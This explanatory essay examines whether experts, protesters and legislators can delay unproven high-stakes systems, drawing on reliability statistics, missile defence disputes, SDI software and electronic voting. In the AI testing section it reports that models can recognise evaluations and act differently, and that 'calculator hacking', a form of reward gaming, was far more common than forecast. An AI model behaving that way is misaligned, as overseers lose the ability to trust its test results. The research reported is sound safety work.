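# Can outside experts, protesters and legislators stop an unproven high-stakes system before release?

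## What "unproven" means and who can stop a release

Governments and companies sometimes prepare to release a technical system before anyone has shown that it is reliable enough for its purpose. Releasing a system means putting it into real use or offering it to people outside the organisation that developed it. People outside the project often object when a failure could kill people, corrupt an election or expose private data. Such disputes arose over American missile defence in the late 1960s, and later over electronic voting, facial recognition, driverless cars and the frontier models of 2026, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day.

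Outside experts are technically qualified people who neither work for the developer nor depend on its money. They publish criticism, and some stage failure demonstrations, public tests or attacks in which the system visibly fails. Protesters march and rally. Legislators hold hearings, write laws and control public money. Insiders, meaning the developer's own employees and executives, sometimes side with these objectors. When any of these groups succeeds, the result may be a delay (the system comes out later than planned), a restriction (it reaches fewer people or does less) or a cancellation (it never comes out).

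A system is unproven when there is not yet evidence that it is reliable enough for its intended use. It may still turn out to be excellent. How reliable it must be depends on the use. Software that mislabels one photograph in a thousand is good enough for holiday albums but far too unreliable for naming criminal suspects.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving for it gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the strongest claim supported at 95% confidence is that the system fails less than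 about once in a hundred trials.

Medicine uses the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns against reading "zero events" as proof of harmlessness. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. These are also good questions to ask any developer whose system has no recorded harms.

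In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death, the distance n at which 3/n equals that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 without killing anyone. By the same rule, that record was still compatible with a death rate some 200 times that of human drivers.

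A clean run is the easy case. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distance for harder questions and for more common kinds of failure, with times for the same hundred cars:

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures on test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
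| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than for human drivers (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 80% power in the last row is the chance that the test would detect a real improvement of that size. The top row matters most for the disputes that follow, because the fleet could in principle show within about a month that it crashes no more often than people do, but would need more than a decade to show that it kills no more often. Developers and critics can therefore both be right about the same cars if they are talking about different failures.

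Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in, and they expected some uncertainty to remain whatever the method. They did not conclude that the cars should stay off the road. Waiting can also lead to deaths, because if a test fails to recognise a car that is safer than human drivers, people keep driving themselves.

Aircraft and nuclear plants have stricter requirements, which take even longer to test. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. With one unit on test, the expected wait for a single failure is over a million years; with 10,000 units it is 114 years. The paper finds one exception, for systems that act rarely in service and can be run quickly in tests. A program that receives one input a day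 in service, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need about 16 months of testing. But the testers must also work out the right answer for every input, which can take far longer than running the program.

Developers usually reply that, besides test runs, they have a record of earlier products, careful design and perhaps mathematical proofs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that combining such evidence helps, but not dramatically. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in a row therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. A proof covers only a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

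Some complex products do achieve extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. People learned how reliable the switches were by operating a great many of them, which isn't possible before a first release. More than thirty years later, in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) was still asking what regulators should do about expensive analyses that find accidents improbable enough to authorise operation but are "so often wrong".

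### When the tests differ from the use

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent and that test conditions resemble those of use. Both assumptions can easily fail, and when they do, the system usually looks more reliable than it is. For example, ten thousand miles driven around the same dry suburban streets provide far fewer than ten thousand miles' worth of independent trials. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that in 1993 nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. The released system must also be the same one that was tested. A repair can introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free trials starts again after every change.

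AI models fit these assumptions poorly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers evaluate models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service process billions a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which would permit three million failures a day at a billion daily queries. To narrow this gap, Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer under repeated sampling, then extrapolated from the riskiest queries to larger numbers. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method is useful, but they tested it only up to a thousand times the size of the test set, and going from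 a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They also assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists three faults of the usual evaluations: they cover too few uses, they favour difficult or artificial prompts, and models can often recognise them as tests and behave differently. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, instead used the company's own data. They gave a new model the openings of real conversations with its predecessor and counted the misbehaviour in its replies. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which was 21 times more common than predicted. Forecasts from public chat logs were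 weaker but still somewhat informative, so outside experts can attempt the same check, at a disadvantage.

Outsiders have one statistical advantage because a single failure can discredit a claim of very high reliability, while even a long record without failures supports only a modest claim. If a developer claims one failure in a million trials and the system fails within the first thousand, either the claim is wrong or something with a probability of about one in a thousand has happened. This reasoning assumes that the trials were chosen at random. An attacker deliberately picks the weakest spot, so a successful attack proves that a fault exists but not how often ordinary use would trigger it. Whether that matters depends on the system. In an election, a real adversary would also look for the weakest spot, so showing that a fault would rarely occur by chance doesn't resolve the concern.

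*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for deciding when to stop testing. The method sets an upper bound on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, and testing ends when this bound drops below a chosen threshold. The standard bound holds when the tester fixes the length of the test in advance, but a developer who checks the results every day and stops on a good one gets a bound that is too low. Li and colleagues' bound stays valid whenever the tester stops. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and testing can't settle that choice because it is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

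### Who can stop a release

A veto holder is a person or body able to stop a release on its own authority. There are five main types.

| Veto holder | How it stops a release | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's chief executive or board | Decides not to ship | Owners, investors or a minister may overrule or replace them |
| Buyer | Refuses the system or ends the contract | Other buyers may still take it |
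| Regulator | Withholds or suspends permission | It needs a law that makes permission necessary |
| Legislature | Bans the use, sets conditions or denies the money | It is slow and needs a majority |
| Court | Orders the developer to hold off | It needs a plaintiff and a law that the release would break |

The Pentagon was both the sponsor and the buyer of SERVE, its internet-voting project (see "Electronic voting, 2003 to 2026"). Apple itself decided what to do about its photo scanning (see "Facial recognition, photo scanning and screen recording, 2018 to 2025").

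What happens by default matters as much as who has the power to stop a release. Political scientists use the related term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. If a release needs a licence, a budget line and a customer's signature, objectors can stop it by persuading any one of the people who must approve these. If a company needs nobody's permission, it can release by default, and objectors must persuade the company itself or get someone to create a veto. Whether a licence is required may well affect objectors' chances more than the quality of their argument does.

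### How objectors reach a veto holder

Most objectors cannot veto a release. They can persuade the person who decides, turn buyers or users against the system, change the law, or withhold skilled labour that the developer needs. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) analysed where AI researchers and technology workers got this leverage between 2013 and 2019. The paper predates the current generation of AI products, and most of the mechanisms it describes apply well beyond AI.

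Belfield's discussion of persuasion draws on research into "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and a policy aim. Such groups tend to succeed when the issue is uncertain and prominent, they have access to decision-makers, respected quantitative data exist, and their aims fit the institution's own norms. They also do better early, while the question is still technical, and when they are more united than their opponents. Timing is a problem for anyone trying to stop a release, because by the time a launch date is public, the developer has spent its money and made promises, and the early technical phase is over.

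Buyers and users have the most influence over firms that sell to the public. Belfield compares Google, which relies on ordinary people choosing its services, with Palantir, a data-analysis company that relies on a few large clients. Bad publicity can hurt Google directly, but objectors would probably have to reach Palantir's clients to have a similar effect.

Changing the law can bind every developer at once, but it takes a long time. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in early 2013, and by the end of that year the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. An open letter in 2015 eventually drew 4,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers, but there was still no ban when Belfield wrote.

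Belfield saw AI workers' bargaining power as unusually strong because specialists were scarce and a company could not replace them quickly. Some with little experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Outsiders can also apply pressure by withholding their cooperation if the developer needs it. Also in April 2018, 50 researchers pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean institute, over a suspected link to autonomous weapons, and KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on them. It is hard to tell from the clarification whether KAIST ever had such a project.

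Belfield's paper also gives reasons for caution. Technology workers had few unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many of them quiet even after they left. Campaigns against contracts with American immigration and border agencies had no clear success. Belfield expected the supply of specialists to grow and thought the period in which they had influence might be getting shorter. The paper's examples illustrate its theory, but they cannot show how often such pressure works because there is no comparison group of similar projects that met no resistance. An appendix treats employees as veto players in their own right, which seems a stretch. A mass refusal can make a project slow and expensive, but management can usually hire replacements or buy what it needs elsewhere, and employees who resign have no authority of their own to stop the project.

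### The developer's choice as an inequality

If the developer is free to decide, and decides on money alone, its choice comes down to one comparison. It delays when

C < Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × Lᵢ

where C is the cost of delay, meaning whatever the developer loses by releasing later in revenue, market position, funding or contracts. Each Lᵢ is a possible loss to the developer, pᵢ is its probability if the release goes ahead now, and qᵢ is its probability after the delay. The right-hand side is the expected loss that delay would avoid.

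Suppose a company can delay a release for twelve weeks at a cost of $120 million, and the extra work would remove two risks. The first is a 2% chance of a failure that would cost the company $2 billion, an expected loss of $40 million. The second is a 5% chance that a regulator or court blocks the product, which would cost $300 million, an expected loss of $15 million. Delay would cost $120 million and avoid only $55 million in expected losses, so the company would release. But if objectors take their evidence to the regulator and raise the chance of a block to 40%, the expected loss from a block rises to $120 million. Total expected losses are then $160 million, which is more than the cost of delay, so the company would do better to wait.

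The objectors changed the company's decision without changing the system's reliability. They raised the risk that somebody else would block the release from 5% to 40%, though anything above about 27% would have been enough. They could also have tried to change the company's own estimate of failure. If a failure demonstration had convinced the executives that the chance of the $2 billion loss was 6% instead of 2%, delay would have made financial sense even with the risk of a block still at 5%.

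This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that delay removes the risks. If twelve weeks would only halve them, delay avoids $80 million even after the objectors' campaign, and the company releases anyway. Objectors are therefore in a stronger position if they can say what the developer should do with the extra time than if they only ask for more of it. Competition affects the other side of the inequality, the cost of delay. A rival about to launch raises that cost for a company acting alone, while a rule that holds every company back removes much of it.

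The developer's total includes harm to third parties only if the law or customers make the developer pay for it. Suppose the invented case also has a 2% chance of $5 billion in harm to bystanders, an expected $100 million. If the victims cannot sue and customers do not care, the company's total stays at $55 million and it releases. If courts would make it pay in full, the total is $155 million and it waits, so liability law can delay a release without any protest. Insurance or a cap on damages makes release more likely by shifting part of the loss back onto others.

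Real decisions are messier than this inequality. Executives guess at the probabilities, and some care about strangers without any legal reason to. A government department considers political embarrassment and military need as well as dollars. The inequality is still a good way to find out what a given objection was supposed to change. An open letter that changes neither side of it may not delay the release, even if everything in the letter is correct.

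### Telling whether an objection caused a delay

A release delayed after a protest may have been delayed for other reasons, and both sides have motives to explain the delay in a way that suits them. Campaigners like to claim victories. A developer may attribute a delay to "safety" when an unfinished product made it inevitable, or deny that it yielded to pressure for fear of inviting more.

Timing is the easiest thing to check. The objection has to come before the decision, which can be made weeks before it is announced. If a long-settled plan is dropped soon after an objection, that suggests the objection may have mattered. Stated reasons carry more weight when they are specific and go against the speaker's interests. Others can test an official's claim about a particular flaw in a named report much more easily than a statement like "we have listened to feedback". Minutes, internal messages,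 budget documents and testimony under oath are better evidence still, because they can show what the veto holder knew and which options were being considered. However, these records often become public only years later, if at all, and a written justification can itself come after the real decision.

The last check is to try to rule out other explanations. Money may have run out, a supplier may have failed, a competitor may have changed the market, or an election may have brought in a minister who never liked the project. It helps to ask whether the release would have gone ahead on the planned date had nobody objected, and whether similar projects that met no opposition were delayed at about the same time. Sometimes people who already wanted to stop used the objection as a reason. The objection then had some influence, but it would have achieved little against a determined developer.

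Project Maven passes the timing check. The news broke in March 2018, the employees' letter followed in April, and Google announced its decision in June. Belfield provides no internal record of how Google decided and does not examine what else influenced the company, so it is plausible but not proven that the employees caused the decision.

A developer that expects a fight may drop a plan before announcing it. Public disputes also leave out this kind of success, because there is no announced release date to delay or campaign to credit.

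## Missile defence and the argument that its software could not be trusted, 1968 to 1993

An anti-ballistic-missile (ABM) system is meant to destroy nuclear warheads in flight. Engineers can test its interceptors, radars and computers one at a time, but nobody can stage the attack it has to stop, so it is hard to see how anyone could prove it reliable before deployment. American scientists twice raised this problem with governments that wanted to go ahead anyway, first over the Sentinel and Safeguard systems of the late 1960s and then over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Reagan launched in 1983.

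### Sentinel and Safeguard

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, repeatedly rejected the Army's requests to deploy an ABM system. He thought the money would save more American lives if spent on other things, and he feared an arms race between missiles and defences. President Johnson overruled him in 1967, partly for fear that Republicans would campaign on an "ABM gap" the following year (Spinardi, 2010, *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*). McNamara then announced Sentinel, a "thin" defence against China, which did not yet have a missile that could reach the United States.

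In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin, of IBM, and Hans Bethe, of Cornell University, published the technical case against ABM systems in *Scientific American*. Bethe had advised the government on strategic weapons since the Second World War, and the Pentagon had let him use some previously secret material. Their main objection was that an attacker could get past the defence with fairly cheap countermeasures. Above the atmosphere there is no air resistance, so a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead and the defender has to work out which is which. Lower down, the air slows the decoys and reveals them, but by then an interceptor has only seconds left and can protect only a small area. An attacker could also set off a nuclear explosion at high altitude to blind the radars over part of the sky.

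Supporters of the system talked mostly about the threat from the growing number of Soviet missiles. They said engineers could solve any technical problems once the country committed to building it. *Stopping Sentinel* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) calls the result a standoff rather than a debate.

The article persuaded many scientists, but the public took notice only when the Army went looking for sites. Eight of the first ten areas it named were near big cities. In October 1968 John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory outside Chicago, read in his local paper that the Army might put nuclear-armed interceptors in a nearby suburb. He and some colleagues spent two weeks reading congressional hearings and telephoning the Sentinel command in Alabama, and then went to the press. One of their arguments, which anyone could easily check, was that Spartan, the long-range interceptor,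 could fly some 400 miles, so its base didn't need to be close to the city it defended.

In Westchester, where the Army was considering the town dump as a missile site, one resident told a reporter, "We'd rather have the dump." At a meeting there in December, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people raised their hands against the site. The Army switched to Libertyville, north of Chicago, and the physicists handed out leaflets there that mapped the sixty square miles an accidental explosion would flatten. Over 2,000 people came to a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts.

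On 6 February 1969 Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, halted Sentinel pending a review. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, said the halt was meant to "pull the teeth of public criticism", though a new administration might have reviewed the programme anyway. Five weeks later Nixon announced Safeguard, which used much the same equipment but kept it away from the cities. The first two sites would guard Minuteman nuclear missiles in Montana and North Dakota.

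The suburban residents had won, but most of the scientists had not, because they had always worried much more about the arms race than about an accident near Chicago. The residents who filled the meeting halls had objected to particular sites, and the government could satisfy them by moving the sites.

From March 1969, outside scientists testified before congressional committees that had traditionally heard only from government experts. All the former presidential science advisers opposed Safeguard. Critics said the system was too complicated, that each site depended on a single vulnerable radar, and that nobody could test it properly. Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy, said in Time's *The ABM* that analysts lacked vital data about both the attack and the defence, so "we just pick some numbers that seem rational".

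Laird answered that the way to learn whether Safeguard worked was to build the first two sites. This would take five years, which left time to fix whatever went wrong, and Congress could decide about the other sites afterwards. Using deployment as the test would have exposed everyday operating faults, but it couldn't have shown how the system would cope with a Soviet attack.

Nixon's staff estimated in March that the Senate would reject the plan by 58 votes to 42. After Nixon had lobbied for months, the Senate split 50–50 on 6 August over an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, to stop both research and deployment. An amendment fails on a tie, and Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* reported that this one had already lost when Vice President Agnew cast the vote that many accounts credit with saving Safeguard. A milder amendment, which would have permitted research but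 not deployment, failed the same day by 49 to 51, according to the roll-call archive Voteview.

In private the administration shared many of the critics' doubts. In a March 1969 memo that Spinardi found, Kissinger told Nixon they could claim the system would work only against accidental launches, early Chinese missiles and a few kinds of limited attack. In one analysis, the Army projected that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out Soviet strike. Bell Laboratories, the prime contractor, warned the White House in April 1970 that Safeguard would meet its specifications but contribute very little to its military missions. By January 1971 Kissinger was complaining that the government was "justifying a missile defense which won't work".

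Congress kept the programme small. In 1970 the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected four sites meant to defend the population against China, but approved two more to defend missiles. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against removing the money for additional sites. By then the administration was relying more on diplomacy to argue against delay. A White House aide showed wavering senators a telegram in which the chief American negotiator said that arms talks with the Soviet Union depended on the expansion. In 1971 the committee rejected a site for Washington.

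In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each of them two sites, and in 1974 they reduced this to one. According to Primack and von Hippel, Laird told Congress that he had accepted the treaty because, after three and a half years of trying, he had concluded that Congress would never authorise the full system. This is strong evidence that the opposition limited Safeguard. But the Soviet Union also had to agree, and Nixon later claimed that he had always wanted the system as a bargaining chip. Spinardi doubts this, because Nixon pushed hard for defending the population, the part of the system that Congress liked least.

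The Army finished one site, near Grand Forks in North Dakota. It became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down. Brookings, a Washington research institute, notes that the Army had already decided to close the site in July 1976, and the Secretary of Defense had told Congress in early 1974 that it would run at full capacity for only a year. A Soviet attack could overwhelm the site, and the treaty barred the Army from building a second one. The objectors had got most of the system cancelled and helped to make the remainder pointless, but by then the government had spent nearly $6 billion.

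### Parnas's argument against the SDI software

In March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars, would use sensors and weapons, many of them in space, to attack Soviet missiles at every stage of their flight. Bethe and Garwin returned to the subject with two other physicists in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (1984). They argued that the programme was unlikely ever to protect the whole country and would set off a major expansion of the arms race.

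David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, raised a different problem. He had been a consultant to the US Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had no political objection to weapons work. He joined a panel that advised the Pentagon's SDI office on battle-management software. The panel had ten members, each paid $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his resignation, which were published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

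The essays start from the difference between software and other engineered products. In most physical products, a small change in input causes only a small change in output. If a bridge holds under ten tonnes and under twenty, an engineer can be fairly sure that it holds under fifteen. That inference is unsafe for software, because a single altered digit can send a program down a completely different path. Computer hardware has the same weakness in principle, but manufacturers build it from many copies of a few small circuits and can test each kind exhaustively. Software has little such repetition. A program that depends on just 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has about a trillion combinations, which would take 35 years to test at a thousand a second.

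In practice, Parnas wrote, programmers make software reliable by trial and error. They release a program once new faults turn up slowly enough to satisfy the management, and then they repair what the users find. The Navy sent programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix code. SDI would offer no such opportunity, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear war, and the war would be over before anyone could correct the program. Parnas listed six features of the battle-management software that made it harder to trust than earlier military programs:

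| Feature | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the enemy's missiles and decoys in advance | Programmers must guess what the targets will look like, and the enemy can change them on the day |
| The attack may destroy some of the computers, sensors and links | Programs have coped with damage only when failures were rare, independent and predictable, with spare capacity and flexible deadlines |
| There can be no realistic test before use | Even small changes to aircraft software need flight tests, and faults still appear in battle |
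| The battle is very short | Nobody has time to find and repair faults |
| Deadlines are absolute, but the workload is unknown | Programmers cannot plan for a worst case that they cannot predict |
| Many weapons and sensors have their own software, which keeps changing | Each change can upset the other parts, and the whole would be larger than any earlier system |

Parnas did not think a mathematical proof that the program was correct could make up for the missing test. The programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long, while another government panel expected SDI to need some 10 million instructions. Even a proof of that size would not have satisfied him, because the enemy would choose the details of the attack, so nobody could write a trustworthy specification to check the program against. The software also had to keep working after the enemy had destroyed part of the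 equipment. In 20 years Parnas had seen one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it rested on "extremely unrealistic assumptions".

Parnas was no more hopeful about artificial intelligence, a term he thought people used in two senses. Some meant any program that solved a problem which had previously needed human intelligence. Parnas admired the best of this work but found no general technique in it that would help with SDI. Others meant rule-based programming, in which programmers ask experts for their rules of thumb and write these into the software. He called this approach dangerous. The rules were usually incomplete and inconsistent, programmers added a new one whenever a case went wrong, and nobody could predict when the resulting program would fail. For parts of SDI there were no experts to consult, since Parnas doubted that anybody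 could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Modern machine learning does not need hand-written rules, but it would still need realistic examples of an attack.

In 1977 the Navy asked Parnas to rebuild one of its programs with the best academic methods. The job should have taken two to four years but was still going on in 1985. The methods reduced errors without eliminating them. They worked best for people who had already built a similar system, and nobody had built one similar to SDI.

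Doubts about the software also affected strategy. The United States could give up its nuclear missiles only if it was confident that the defence would work. Otherwise, a president would have to keep the missiles and plan for war on the assumption that Soviet warheads would get through, as before. Soviet planners could not count on the software failing, so they would have a reason to build more missiles. Eight people at Berkeley made a similar point in the *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, which predicted that a limited defence would encourage "additional offensive overkill". On this reasoning, it isn't enough that the software might well work, because commanders cannot change their plans unless they know that it will.

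### The replies

Parnas had allies in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which computer scientists worried about nuclear war had founded earlier in the decade. Its newsletter carried Jacky's report on a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between four prominent computer scientists. Jacky recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the national press also covered the debate.

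At the end of 1985 the Eastport group, the panel that Parnas had left, proposed many battle stations that would work largely on their own instead of a single, tightly coordinated system. Each program could then be smaller, engineers could learn about the whole system by testing a few stations, and a fault in one station would not bring down the others. Danny Cohen, who chaired the group, told a Senate subcommittee that December that programmers could do the job without any breakthrough. At the same hearing, which Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories said that a large system could compensate for its errors. His example was the telephone network, which was more reliable than its individual parts.

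Parnas replied that his objections applied to decentralised designs too. He said that the telephone network had been in heavy use for years and that no enemy was trying to make it fail. He was probably right about the design. Suppose three stations each have a 10% chance of missing a warhead. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if all three run software that makes the same wrong guess about Soviet decoys, they may all miss it one time in ten. Decentralisation helps a great deal against random faults but very little against a shared mistake, which an intelligent attacker would look for.

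Charles Seitz, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology who was also on the panel, told the Los Angeles Times he was not convinced that the system was "either feasible or infeasible". His position was reasonable in 1985, when nobody had settled on a design. It justified paying for research, but it did not support those already promising a shield.

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, thought Parnas had claimed far too much. In the draft statements *Computing for SDI*, McCarthy (1985) wrote that "no law of computer science" prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. He suggested testing the software in simulated battles that were harder than the real one, and using computers to prove parts of it correct. He pointed out that many existing programs contain emergency routines that are too dangerous or too expensive to trigger in a test. AT&T's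 electronic switching software was about as long as SDI's was expected to be, and by his account it had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end.

In December McCarthy drafted a *Statement on SDI*, in which he accused the critics of "wishful thinking". He argued that software had caused far fewer failures than hardware in the space programme, which suggested that extra money and effort could solve SDI's software problems. He admitted that he was relying partly on impressions from newspapers and proposed a proper survey of past systems.

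McCarthy was right that no theorem ruled the software out. Parnas sometimes wrote as if it were impossible to build, but his evidence did not establish that. His better claim was that even if somebody wrote a correct program, nobody would have good grounds for believing it was correct. Simulation doesn't solve this problem, because the people who write the simulator have to guess at the enemy's decoys and tactics just as the programmers do.

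However, one line in McCarthy's notes is harder to answer: "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." A Soviet general who expected to lose half his missiles on the way might decide not to attack. Parnas judged SDI by Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and a defence of unknown reliability is useless for that purpose. It might have some value for the more modest purpose of deterrence, although the Soviet Union could offset the expected losses by building more missiles. Much of the disagreement about software was about which of these purposes SDI was supposed to serve.

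### The boycott, the official studies and the budget

Other scientists refused to work on the programme. Petitions on several campuses merged into a single pledge not to seek or accept money from the SDI office. Kogut, who supported the boycott, wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that nearly 7,000 researchers had signed, including more than 3,800 senior academics and nearly 60% of the combined faculties of the top 20 physics departments. The campaign said its "overriding reason" was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely.

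The numbers show that opposition was widespread, but they are weaker evidence about whether the technology would work, because many of the signers had no special knowledge of missiles or software and the pledge mixed political reasons with technical ones. McCarthy's complaint about wishful thinking applies to some extent to the signers, but much less to Parnas, who had spent years on military software. The boycott probably did not leave the Pentagon short of labour, since it could still hire weapons laboratories and defence contractors.

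Two formal studies went into more detail. The American Physical Society appointed a panel, with access to classified information, to examine the lasers and particle beams that SDI might use. The panel concluded in 1987 that the country would need at least another decade of intensive research before it could make an informed decision about such weapons. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own adviser on technical questions, examined the software and found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Parnas had given a similar warning three years earlier.

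Congress never used its power to end SDI by refusing to pay for it. It regularly gave the administration less than it requested, but annual funding rose from about $1.4 billion in the 1985 fiscal year to more than $3 billion by the late 1980s. Kogut claimed that the scientists' campaign had convinced many members of Congress. It may have, but there were also budgetary reasons to cut. Gordon's article quotes Edward Rowny, an arms control adviser to the administration, who expected concerns about military spending and the federal deficit to make it hard to get more money for strategic weapons.

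SDI also gave local protesters little to organise against, because it was a research programme with no bases to build. Sentinel would have put nuclear warheads near people's homes, and residents complained to their representatives every week. Without a similar local threat, the case against SDI depended on arguments about software and lasers that few voters had reason to follow.

The military lowered its aims before the programme ended. In the late 1980s Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for a system that would stop only part of a Soviet attack and so help American missiles to survive it. This was much closer to McCarthy's purpose than to Reagan's, and at an estimated $75 billion the military had little interest in buying it. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI office and gave priority to defence against shorter-range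 missiles.

Experts probably contributed to the smaller budgets and lower aims by giving sceptical legislators specific objections that the Pentagon struggled to answer. The case that they ended the programme is much weaker. Parnas resigned eight years before it ended, and Congress kept funding it throughout. By 1993 the proposed weapons were still far from ready, the reduced version was still very expensive, and the Soviet Union, the enemy it was meant for, had collapsed. SDI might well have ended at about the same time if Parnas had stayed on his panel.

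Missile defence itself survived, and in 2002 President George W. Bush approved deployment of Ground-based Midcourse Defense to protect the United States against small attacks from countries such as North Korea and Iran. Spinardi acknowledges that the technology had improved significantly since the 1970s, but attributes the change in attitudes mainly to the smaller threat. When he wrote in 2010, critics still disputed whether the system would work.

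## Electronic voting, 2003 to 2026

Engineers could never rehearse the nuclear attack that missile defence had to stop. Elections happen all the time, but the secret ballot makes their results hard to check. If a bank pays the wrong person, the customer sees it on a statement and the bank can trace the payment. Election officials must not be able to trace a vote to the person who cast it, so a computer can record votes wrongly without anybody noticing. In the early 2000s, American computer scientists raised this objection to a Pentagon internet-voting project and to paperless machines at polling stations. The Pentagon dropped its project within weeks, but some states kept the machines for well over a decade.

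### SERVE

The Federal Voting Assistance Program, a Pentagon office with 13 staff, helps some six million soldiers, relatives and other Americans abroad vote in their home districts. Their ballots often arrived late or not at all, and after the 1996 election many voters asked when they could vote by computer. The office ran an internet trial with 84 voters in 2000. The office's report on the trial advised solving the security problems before trying anything bigger, according to Government Executive's *Voted Down*. But Congress had ordered a larger demonstration in time for the 2004 election, and in 2002 the office hired the technology company Accenture to build the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment, or SERVE.

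SERVE would have counted real votes, although it was named an experiment. The $22 million project was open to about 100,000 people from some 50 counties in seven states. They could have voted from any Windows computer with an internet connection, including one in a cybercafe. Their votes would have gone to a central server for local officials to download.

The office asked ten experts to review the system and deliberately included well-known critics of electronic voting. In January 2004, four of the experts gave their own report to the New York Times without waiting for the panel's joint report. The four were the computer scientists David Jefferson, Aviel Rubin, Barbara Simons and David Wagner.

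Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues (2004), in *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)*, praised Accenture's engineers and doubted that any other team could have done better. They objected to voting on home computers over the open internet. A virus on the voter's computer could change the vote before the software encrypted it, while the screen still showed the voter's real choice. An attacker could also set up a fake voting site, look at each vote, pass on the ones he liked and discard the rest, or flood the real site with traffic on election day so that nobody could vote.

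Accenture couldn't fix any of this by improving its own code, because it controlled neither the voters' computers nor the network. The potential scale of fraud was also new, because one person in another country could write a virus that affected thousands of votes. In 2001 a single worm had infected 360,000 computers in 14 hours. Stealing thousands of paper ballots takes many helpers, each of whom may get caught.

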